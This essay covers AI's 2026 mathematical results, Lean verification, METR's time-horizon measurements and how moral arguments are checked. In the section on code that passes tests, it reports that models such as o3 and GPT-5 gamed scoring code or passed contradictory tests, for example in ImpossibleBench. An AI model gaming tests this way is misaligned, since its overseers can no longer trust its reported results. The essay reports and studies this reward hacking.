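The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. OpenAI released a prose proof and a Lean proof that the flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). According to OpenAI's timetable, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes in a post with the same title (2026), the company launched its agents on 1 September and they had a solution about 88 hours later. A second model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify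 it.

Lean therefore came too late to guide the search. The agents could test calculations along the way by running code, but no program could check whether a half-finished argument was leading anywhere. They sent one another 2.7 million messages on this problem and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports the company's own cost estimate of "millions of dollars". This is consistent with Willison's calculation that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all its target problems would cost 15 million dollars at public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would be about 6.5 million dollars.

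The final check was still valuable. Konstantin Kakaes, in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), attributes mathematicians' confidence in the result to Lean. Such confidence used to take much longer to establish. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, and Hales and a large team did not finish a formal version until 2014.

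The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that any method of solving 3-SAT, a logic problem whose solutions are quick to check, needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some fixed positive number. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in a blog post, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, that the refutation came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation and stated that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. 3-SAT is therefore easier to solve than most specialists had believed, though P versus NP remains open.

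In December Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every transformation of a standard, well-behaved kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed space inside it into itself. The answer is no. According to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, a model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version then passed the proof checkers. As with Navier–Stokes, the formal check seems to have followed the discovery.

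Of the five cases, only the Jacobian conjecture had a quick, exact check from the start. It concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point of a space to another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this number is the same everywhere and not zero, another polynomial map can always undo the first. To refute it, one needs formulas with a constant, nonzero determinant that send two different points to the same place, and software can confirm both facts almost immediately. By July 2026 somebody using the AI model Fable had found such formulas. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that they are extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find them.

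The conjecture dates from 1939, and for decades mathematicians have had computers that could verify a candidate. The advance came from the generator, which had become good enough to propose the right one.

Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture had no such test. It concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model constructed an infinite family of arrangements in which the number grows as a higher power of *n*. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the company used a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training in mathematics and no system for searching through proof strategies. The proof was in prose, and outside mathematicians had to read it. eWeek also says that critics had recently accused OpenAI of overstating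 an earlier model's part in solving other Erdős problems, which gave the company another reason to want outside readers.

### How much the checker explains

Before these results, the philosophers Dean and Naibo made a respectable case, in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, that significant open questions would stay hard for machines. They started from Alonzo Church's and Alan Turing's 1936 proofs that no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether it follows from a given set of axioms. Even in some simpler theories where such an algorithm exists, it can take impossibly long to run. They also noticed that the successes of automation up to then had a special form. They showed that there exists a number with some property that a program can easily check.

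The results of 2026 refuted the forecast, but the distinction is still useful. In all five, the AI produced an object that nobody had found before. Only the Jacobian counterexample fits Dean and Naibo's form, in which the object and a short calculation settle the question. Nobody can run a 3-SAT algorithm on infinitely many formulas or inspect every subspace of an infinite-dimensional space, so in those cases the object also needed a proof.

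Dean and Naibo point out that "a proof of this statement exists" is itself a claim of the easily checked kind, so listing all possible proofs would in principle turn up any provable theorem. In practice, blind listing is hopeless. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem wrote 130 billion tokens. Even if each token had been a complete proof, with ten options at each step, they would have covered every proof of eleven steps but not every proof of twelve. Their actual proof was far longer, and they found it mostly through their judgement about what to try.

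That judgement came from training, where verifiers probably did matter, since developers now train most reasoning models partly on problems with checkable answers. Automatic checking thus explains AlphaProof's success directly. It explains the 2026 results less directly, as one source of the models' skill and a fast way to confirm their work.

By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to the Quanta Magazine article *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* That figure is a rough guide, since a disclosure can cover anything from polishing the English to finding the proof, and some authors presumably disclose nothing. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. If each needed nine expert readers, as the unit distance proof did, mathematicians would soon have little time for other work. Automatic checking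 is close to a necessity for so many proofs.

### The right theorem, and one worth proving

Lean checks a proof against the statement that somebody typed, which may not be what that person meant. If "2 \*" were missing from the third line of the proof about even numbers, the theorem would mean only that *a* + *b* equals some number *k*. Lean would accept a one-line proof of this worthless theorem.

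Experts make subtler choices of the same kind. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Two ask for a proof that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. The other two ask for a proof that a flow can break down, and allow the solver to add a smooth outside force. OpenAI proved a breakdown with such a force. That answers the official question, but many mathematicians also wanted to know whether a flow can break down without one. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic answered that in November, again with heavy use of AI, as Tao reported on his blog. Both theorems are correct, and Lean can certify both, but it can't help decide which one people should have wanted.

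Still, people have much less left to check. A mathematician who trusts Lean needs to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but can skip the proof.

A proof checker also doesn't measure importance. Lean will confirm that 48,211 + 5,907 = 54,118, and a program could add a million such theorems to its library within a day. People decided the Navier–Stokes problem was worth millions of dollars of computing. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI attributes the effort partly to a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. The company later realised that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had worked on related problems for almost a year using AI tools, including OpenAI's own.

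### The Fields medallists' declaration

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a declaration. Tao, who was one of them, posted the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object to companies treating such problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding.

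The medallists' reasoning closely resembles the account of overoptimisation. For generations, they write, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new insights. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the argument until it was fit for a textbook. Solved problems were a good measure of understanding because people could hardly solve one without learning something new. An AI system that goes straight for the solution can solve more problems without adding to understanding. The medallists also write that companies rush to announce results without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work, and that the AI's ideas "would never become fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them.

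This view of mathematics predates the quarrel. In 1994 the geometer William Thurston wrote that what mathematicians produce is "human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026). In June 2026 the International Mathematical Union endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, by Harris (2026), who co-wrote the declaration, likewise names the expansion of human understanding as the field's primary goal. The new declaration was much harsher than the Leiden one. Tao's signature was part of the surprise, because he had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only months earlier (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*).

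Current AI models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, the mathematician Henry Cohn writes in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026). Their solutions are often messy and needlessly complicated, even when they are correct and contain new ideas, and working through one can be exceptionally unpleasant. A proof adds little if nobody absorbs it, and Cohn gives a human example, Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Other mathematicians have not managed to understand it fully, and even if it is valid, it has had little of the influence one would hope for. Maryna Viazovska, by contrast, solved a problem that Cohn had worked on for years, and the solution gave Cohn and others a great deal to build on.

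Evidence from 2026 suggests that people can absorb some AI results quickly. Researchers had simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, and Tao wrote an explanation of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. But each of those results had one central construction to understand, and a long proof assembled by thousands of agents may take much longer to absorb. Models may also get better at explaining their results.

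More than 7,200 mathematicians had endorsed the declaration by 16 September, but some prominent ones did not, including Timothy Gowers, who also holds a Fields Medal. Gowers agrees that mathematics is in crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, which left no proof for Lean to accept, but he discovered some useful facts about sequences of differences. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) objects to ranking understanding above problem-solving. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he doesn't want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong.

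*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains replies by Timothy Nguyen and M. Levent Doğan. Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medallists' objections will not age well. Mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. Nguyen sees a formally verified machine proof as one more tool of this kind. Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but criticises the profession for long judging people by their lists of publications. Doğan writes that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (Pachter, 2026) similarly argues that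 mathematicians have not nurtured students and ideas with the care that the declaration describes.

Doğan and Pachter do not refute the medallists' main argument. If anything, they strengthen it, because the number of published theorems was already a poor measure of understanding before AI arrived. Nguyen objects more fundamentally, denying that a result needs human understanding to be worth having. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford takes an intermediate position, arguing that mathematicians should preserve the human ability to understand mathematics but should not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

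This disagreement is about what mathematics is for, and no theorem bears on it. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao had told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July that the field needed to start asking philosophical questions about its goals and values. Mathematicians agree on almost every proof, but they have not agreed on the answers to these questions.

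### Definitions, theories and the choice of questions

Much of a mathematician's work is deciding which objects to define and which questions to ask about them. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) explains why this part has no verifier. Within a fixed framework, checking is fast and decisive because a proof either passes or fails. A new concept changes the framework, and its value may lie in questions that nobody could state before it existed.

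They give a test for whether a new concept earns its place. Let *F* be a family of problems, *L*(*f*) the length of the shortest solution to problem *f* that one can find with a fixed amount of searching, and *L*′(*f*) the same length once the new concept π is available. The concept pays for itself if

*L*(π) + Σ *L*′(*f*) < Σ *L*(*f*),

where the sums run over all the problems in *F* and *L*(π) is the length of the definition. Cao and Yang also require that the concept bring some problems within reach that were out of reach before.

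Suppose a definition takes 30 lines and shortens each proof that uses it by 4. If 5 proofs use it, it saves only 20 lines and isn't worth having, but if 100 do, it saves 400. These savings can't be fully counted in advance, because *F* includes problems people will work on in the future. When Arthur Cayley published an abstract definition of a group in 1854, other mathematicians took little notice of it for decades. Groups are now among the most widely used objects in mathematics, but no calculation in 1854 could have included the theorems that came later.

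Programs can apply the test to past work. Cao and Yang mention DreamCoder, a system that solves programming tasks, turns fragments that recur in its solutions into reusable functions, and uses them on later tasks. Someone could similarly measure how much a proposed definition shortens the proofs already in Lean's library. This measure would favor definitions that simplify existing proofs, and would probably miss a concept as far ahead of its uses as Cayley's was.

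Cao and Yang believe that current AI mostly recombines concepts that people supplied. Evidence for this is harder to find than evidence about theorem-proving, because without a verifier for new concepts, progress is hard to measure as well as to train for. A model might already be proposing good definitions that nobody has recognised.

Moral philosophers do a lot of this kind of work. Cao and Yang count the concept of rights among those that changed what people could think about, and nobody could have proved in advance that it was a good one. Philosophers also choose a framework when they ask whether our duties to future people are duties to particular individuals or duties to make the world go better. In mathematics, a good definition eventually lets people prove theorems they could not prove before, and Lean can check those proofs. But when a new moral concept leads to new conclusions,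 philosophers have to argue about the conclusions too.

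## How has AI sped up programming, and what do tests miss?

Lean can confirm that a statement holds for every number. Programmers seldom have a check that strong. Their usual verifier is a test, which runs a piece of code on one example and compares the result with the expected one.

### Tests as benchmark and training signal

The function below, written in the language Python, decides whether a year is a leap year. The three lines after it are tests.

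```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

assert is_leap_year(2024)
assert is_leap_year(2000)
assert not is_leap_year(2026)
```

Here `%` gives the remainder of a division, so `year % 4 == 0` is true when 4 divides the year exactly, and `!=` means "is not equal to". Each `assert` line stops the program with an error unless the claim after it is true. The part in brackets deals with years that end in 00, which are leap years only if 400 divides them, so 2000 was a leap year but 1900 was not.

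A large program may come with thousands of tests, called a test suite, which programmers run after each change to see whether they have broken anything. AI developers therefore had an enormous number of automatic verifiers that other people had already written for their own purposes.

Developers first used tests to measure their models. In 2021 OpenAI released HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises with about eight tests each. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the project's code as it stood at the time. Its change counts as correct if it passes the tests that came with the project's own fix and breaks none of the others.

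Tests can also supply the reward in training. Instead of comparing an answer with a key, as in mathematics, a program runs the tests and awards 1 if they all pass. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this kind of training has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but developers find it harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Models have had the most practice at the kind of task that coding benchmarks measure, so benchmark scores are weak evidence of how well they do work that has no tests.

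### Time horizons

The best-known measure of AI progress in programming comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed measuring a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. The model usually works several times faster than the person.

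METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation estimates the horizon. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. The model then attempts every task six times. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

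*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the time horizon and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* = 4 hours and *β* = 1, the model would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Length is only a rough guide to difficulty for an AI. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

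In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, up from about an hour in March 2025. According to *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, METR kept 222 older tasks and added 36 harder ones in 12 categories.

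The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, points out that METR treats its estimates of human time as exact. Allowing for errors in those estimates changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a consistent error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true value of a horizon measured at 10 hours might then be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

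Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs to do it. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

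### Running out of hard tasks

METR's title adds that capabilities are "getting harder to measure", and one cause is a shortage of tasks that the best models fail. METR (2026) introduced a suite of 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took a person eight hours or longer. If a model solves nearly all the tasks, the data barely constrain the curve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

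The harder tasks added in November extended the range, but METR knows less about how long they take people. Antipov reports that METR used specialists' estimates of the human time for 31 of the 36, rather than measurements. Hiring people to spend hundreds of hours on one task is expensive, and few people have the skills. On programming and optimisation tasks, METR often could not find an expert who did better than the best models.

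### Faster research at Anthropic

If AI speeds up programming, the companies that build AI should notice early, because much of their research consists of writing and running code. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week investigation of this at Anthropic, which METR staff carried out between August and October 2026 with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

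METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure dropped to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Possible explanations for the difference are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

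METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who forecast AI progress, convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

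Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks in Anthropic's research. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but readers have to trust METR on it. The evidence they can inspect is mostly benchmark scores, which are the least informative kind about work without tests.

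### Code that passes and is wrong

Here is another version of the leap-year function:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The faulty function passes all three tests but is wrong about 1900 and 2100. It gets 2000 right by luck, so the test for that year doesn't adequately check how it handles years ending in 00. A test for 1900 would have caught the mistake, but a hundred more tests on years between 1901 and 2099 would not.

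A third version also passes:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

This function lists the expected answers instead of applying a rule, so it is wrong about every leap year that isn't in the tests. A programmer could write the second version by mistake, but is unlikely to write the third that way. A training process that only rewards passing these tests would give all three versions the same score.

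Models do sometimes cheat on tests in this way. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating. Shortly before that, METR had reported that OpenAI's o3 model gamed the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of machine-learning research tasks, but in fewer than 1% at a larger set of mostly software tasks. A likely reason is that the model could read the scoring code in the first set. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini changed tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by ignoring the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version. Newer models may behave differently, but METR still searches its runs for cheating and has people review the suspicious ones before it publishes a time horizon.

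Code that doesn't cheat the tests can also pass them and still be unusable. In August 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early that year, 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. Its code passed the tests on 38% of them. METR staff reviewed the work by hand and found none of it ready to add to the projects, because it had problems such as missing documentation, too few tests of its own or poor style. On its page about time horizons, METR now notes that AI performance "drops substantially" when people judge the whole result.

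METR repeated the comparison in March 2026 with maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed changes written by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. About half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests would not have been merged. That figure allows for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they also rejected some human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because, unlike human contributors, they could not revise their code after a maintainer objected.

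Even so, a maintainer is much better off reading two passing changes to find a good one than reading everything a model writes.

### Work that no program can score

In November 2026 METR also gave models tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing new evaluations for METR's own research. METR's staff scored the proposals and found none good enough to use. According to Antipov, the models tended to propose familiar tests with automatically checkable results, even when the instructions asked for something else. However, Newsroom America reports that recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model a year earlier was "clearly below the bar".

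Models were also unreliable judges of models as strong as themselves or stronger, whose work they scored too highly, though they graded weaker models' work much as METR's researchers did. Claude Opus 5.5 scored some of GPT-6 Astra's work about 0.2 higher than a human expert did, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a verifier with the same weakness, which missed most of a strong generator's mistakes.

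The task closest to ethics was grading critiques of philosophical arguments, in which METR compared the models' grades with experts' grades. The best models did better than METR's estimate for an expert who spends five minutes on a critique, but no public model matched an expert who spends fifteen. The gap is smaller than one might expect for a subject without an automatic verifier, but it measures agreement with experts rather than accuracy.

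METR used too few hard-to-verify tasks to estimate a growth rate like the one for programming. Faisal quotes METR's Matt Putz, who considers such tasks much harder to study and "especially to quantify".

### More code or more working software?

Companies can easily count lines of code, but they care about working software, which AI has probably increased much less.

In November OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Part of the difference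 arises because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while an employee's task may depend on old conversations and undocumented habits. The ratios are rough because Naam estimated the METR horizons from other benchmark scores instead of measuring them.

In the most careful experiments on productivity, researchers randomly choose which tasks people can do with AI. A METR trial from early 2025 did this with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed that it had made them 20% faster.

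METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) gives results from a later experiment. Developers who had also taken part in the first experiment took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. The estimates probably understate the speedup, because 30% to 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the experiment lost some of the work where AI helped most. METR thought it likely that developers were getting more out of AI than a year earlier, and decided to redesign the study.

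Surveys can't supply the missing evidence if developers misjudge their own speed by as much as they did in the first trial. Anthropic supported a claim about the risks of automated research partly with a staff survey, but METR (2026) objected that the answers were little evidence because the sample was small and accurate self-reports are hard to get.

If AI speeds up only the coding, the rest of the work limits how much faster a project can go. For example, if coding takes half of a team's time, and reading, planning and talking to users take the other half, then making coding ten times as fast cuts the total time to 0.5/10 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original. The team is then about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. Readers discussed this limit under a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, on how much faster Anthropic's research has become. One described a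 milder bottleneck, in which their team could test more product ideas for less money than before but found good ones about as often.

Even with these limits, programming has gained far more from AI than the leap-year examples suggest. Tests are a poor guarantee of correct code, but people also find errors by using the software. If a program contains the second leap-year function, someone will eventually enter a date in 1900 and see a 29 February that never happened. The programmer then corrects the function and adds `assert not is_leap_year(1900)` to the test suite, which will catch the same mistake in all later code, whether a person or an AI writes it.

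This correction is slow and incomplete. Some errors stay hidden for years, and others survive because people have come to depend on them. Microsoft Excel still treats 1900 as a leap year to stay compatible with an older spreadsheet program, though everyone can agree that the date is wrong. People may act on a mistaken moral argument for a long time without any failure this obvious, and those who suffer as a result may have trouble convincing others that anything has gone wrong. If the argument is about what we owe to people in the year 2500, the people affected are not yet alive to object.

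## How are moral arguments checked?

Since a bad moral argument seldom fails as visibly as a faulty program, philosophers have to look for mistakes in the argument itself.

### The surgeon and the five patients

Consequentialism is the view that people should always do whatever has the best outcome. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous a case that seems to refute it. Five patients will die unless each of them gets a new organ. A healthy patient with the right organs comes in for a check-up, and the surgeon could secretly kill this patient and save the five. Most people think that this would be wrong, although one death is better than five. The objection runs as follows:

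1. If people should always do what has the best outcome, then the surgeon should kill the patient if that has the best outcome.
2. Killing the patient has the best outcome.
3. The surgeon should not kill the patient.
4. Therefore, it is not true that people should always do what has the best outcome.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. Lean can check whether an argument is valid. In the code below, T stands for consequentialism, B for the claim that killing the patient has the best outcome, and K for the claim that the surgeon should kill the patient. The arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not".

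```lean
example (T B K : Prop)
    (h1 : T → B → K) (h2 : B) (h3 : ¬K) : ¬T :=
  fun t => h3 (h1 t h2)
```

The last line is a proof by contradiction, which Lean accepts. If consequentialism were true, premises 1 and 2 would imply that the surgeon should kill the patient, which contradicts premise 3.

### What is quick to check

People can confirm this argument's validity without Lean. Its three claims can be true or false in eight combinations, and only one makes all the premises true. In that combination, B is true and K and T are false, as the conclusion requires.

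Consistency is just as easy to check here. Consequentialism and the three premises can't all be true, but any three of these four claims are consistent with each other. The check therefore shows that someone who holds all four is mistaken, but not which claim is wrong.

The logician Kurt Gödel left a formal argument for the existence of God, and an automated theorem prover found a contradiction among the axioms in his manuscript that specialists had missed. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), which presents software for formalising moral and legal theories, cites this result. As with Lean's theorems, the formal version of an argument may not match what people meant. If "should" meant "would be justified in" in premise 1 and "would escape blame for" in premise 3, the argument would look valid but would not be.

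Factual premises take longer to check, but people know how to do it. Premise 2 may be false in a real hospital. Suppose that if the killing came to light, frightened people would avoid hospitals and ten of them would die. If the chance of discovery is *q*, killing the patient leads to 1 + 10*q* expected deaths, and doing nothing leads to 5. Killing therefore has the worse outcome whenever *q* is above 40%. A critic of consequentialism can make premise 2 true by stipulating that nobody will ever find out, but the case is then so unlike real life that people may not be judging it as described.

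Another quick check is to apply a principle to a case its author overlooked. Someone impressed by the surgeon example might propose that it is always wrong to kill one person to save five. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked 1,785 philosophers about this and other questions. About 63% favoured turning the trolley and 13% opposed it. For the 63%, the case is a counterexample to the proposed principle. Thinking of a good counterexample can take years, but once someone has described one, others can see in a minute that the principle conflicts with their judgement.

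### One argument, two conclusions

A consequentialist can keep premises 1 and 2, replace premise 3 with consequentialism, and prove the opposite:

```lean
example (T B K : Prop)
    (h1 : T → B → K) (h2 : B) (t : T) : K :=
  h1 t h2
```

Lean also accepts this proof that the surgeon should kill the patient. Philosophers call accepting an unwelcome conclusion like this "biting the bullet".

Logic can show that a set of beliefs is inconsistent without determining which belief to revise. Suppose a philosopher is certain of premises 1 and 2, 60% confident in consequentialism and 90% confident that the surgeon should not kill the patient. Given the two premises, the last two claims can't both be true, so the philosopher's confidence in them can't consistently add up to more than 100%. The philosopher could restore consistency either by lowering confidence in consequentialism to 10% or by lowering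 confidence in the judgement about the surgeon to 40%.

Consequentialists who don't want to accept that a surgeon should kill a patient for their organs can revise the theory. Rule consequentialists hold that people should follow the rules that would have the best outcomes if everybody accepted them. A rule that allowed such killings would frighten people away from hospitals, so the surgeon should not do it. This fits the common judgement, but critics can object that someone who cares about outcomes seems to have no reason to keep the rule when breaking it once would save four more lives. A defender could add an exception for such cases, but enough exceptions would turn the theory back into the original one.

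Many consequentialists seem to resist the uncomfortable conclusion. The 2020 survey also asked about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people, which is closer to the surgeon case. Although 532 philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, only 382 favoured pushing him, so at least 150 of the consequentialists did not.

The slow part is deciding whether premise 3 is true. People can consult their judgement about the surgeon, but they have no independent way to test it. There is some evidence that irrelevant factors affect such judgements. Among the philosophers who would not push the man, 67% favoured turning the trolley in the original case if they had seen the footbridge question first, compared with 84% if they had not. The order of two questions can't change what a bystander ought to do. Judgements about the footbridge were steadier,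 with between 69% and 75% of those who took a side refusing to push, whichever question came first.

The philosopher Peter Singer goes further and argues that people should distrust their reaction to the footbridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the evidence from brain-imaging experiments, in which areas linked to emotion were more active when people considered pushing someone than when they considered similar but less personal killings. Singer argues that evolution gave people a strong aversion to killing at close quarters because they could do so throughout human evolution, whereas they could kill with a trolley only in the past century or two. He sees no moral importance in this difference.

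This may explain the judgement without discrediting it. Evolution presumably also shaped people's concern for saving lives, which consequentialists don't want to give up. To discredit only the judgement, Singer must also assume that how someone kills has no moral importance, which is close to what the two sides disagree about.

### Reflective equilibrium

When a principle conflicts with a judgement about a case, philosophers usually go back and forth between the two, revising whichever seems easier to give up. Nelson Goodman described this approach in the 1950s to explain how people justify rules of logic. People drop a rule if it permits inferences they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. In 1971 John Rawls applied the approach to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* and named its goal reflective equilibrium, the point at which principles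 and judgements agree.

Rawls's method begins with what he called considered judgements, which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. They then propose principles that would explain these judgements, look for conflicts between the two, revise the principles or the judgements, and repeat. In the wide version of the method, which Rawls preferred, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for each, and relevant findings from fields such as psychology and economics.

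Suppose a philosopher starts with three judgements. A doctor who has enough of a drug to save either one patient or five should save the five. A bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one. A surgeon must not kill a patient to save five others with the patient's organs.

| Principle | Drug | Trolley | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what has the best outcome | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |
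| Do what has the best outcome, but never kill | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
| Do what has the best outcome, but never use a person's death as a means | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The last principle permits turning the trolley, because the bystander would save the five even if the side track were empty, but it forbids the surgery, because the surgeon needs the patient's body. Thomson then imagined a side track that loops back to the five, so that only the body of the person on that track stops the trolley. The principle forbids turning the trolley in this case, but Thomson doubted that a little extra track could make turning it wrong. A philosopher has to revise the principle or the judgement, and either change may conflict with other principles or judgements.

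Judgements about cases change. In 2008 Thomson argued that the bystander is not permitted to turn the trolley, reversing a view she had defended for decades. Among philosophers who answered the survey in both 2009 and 2020, the share in favour of turning it fell from 75% to 67%.

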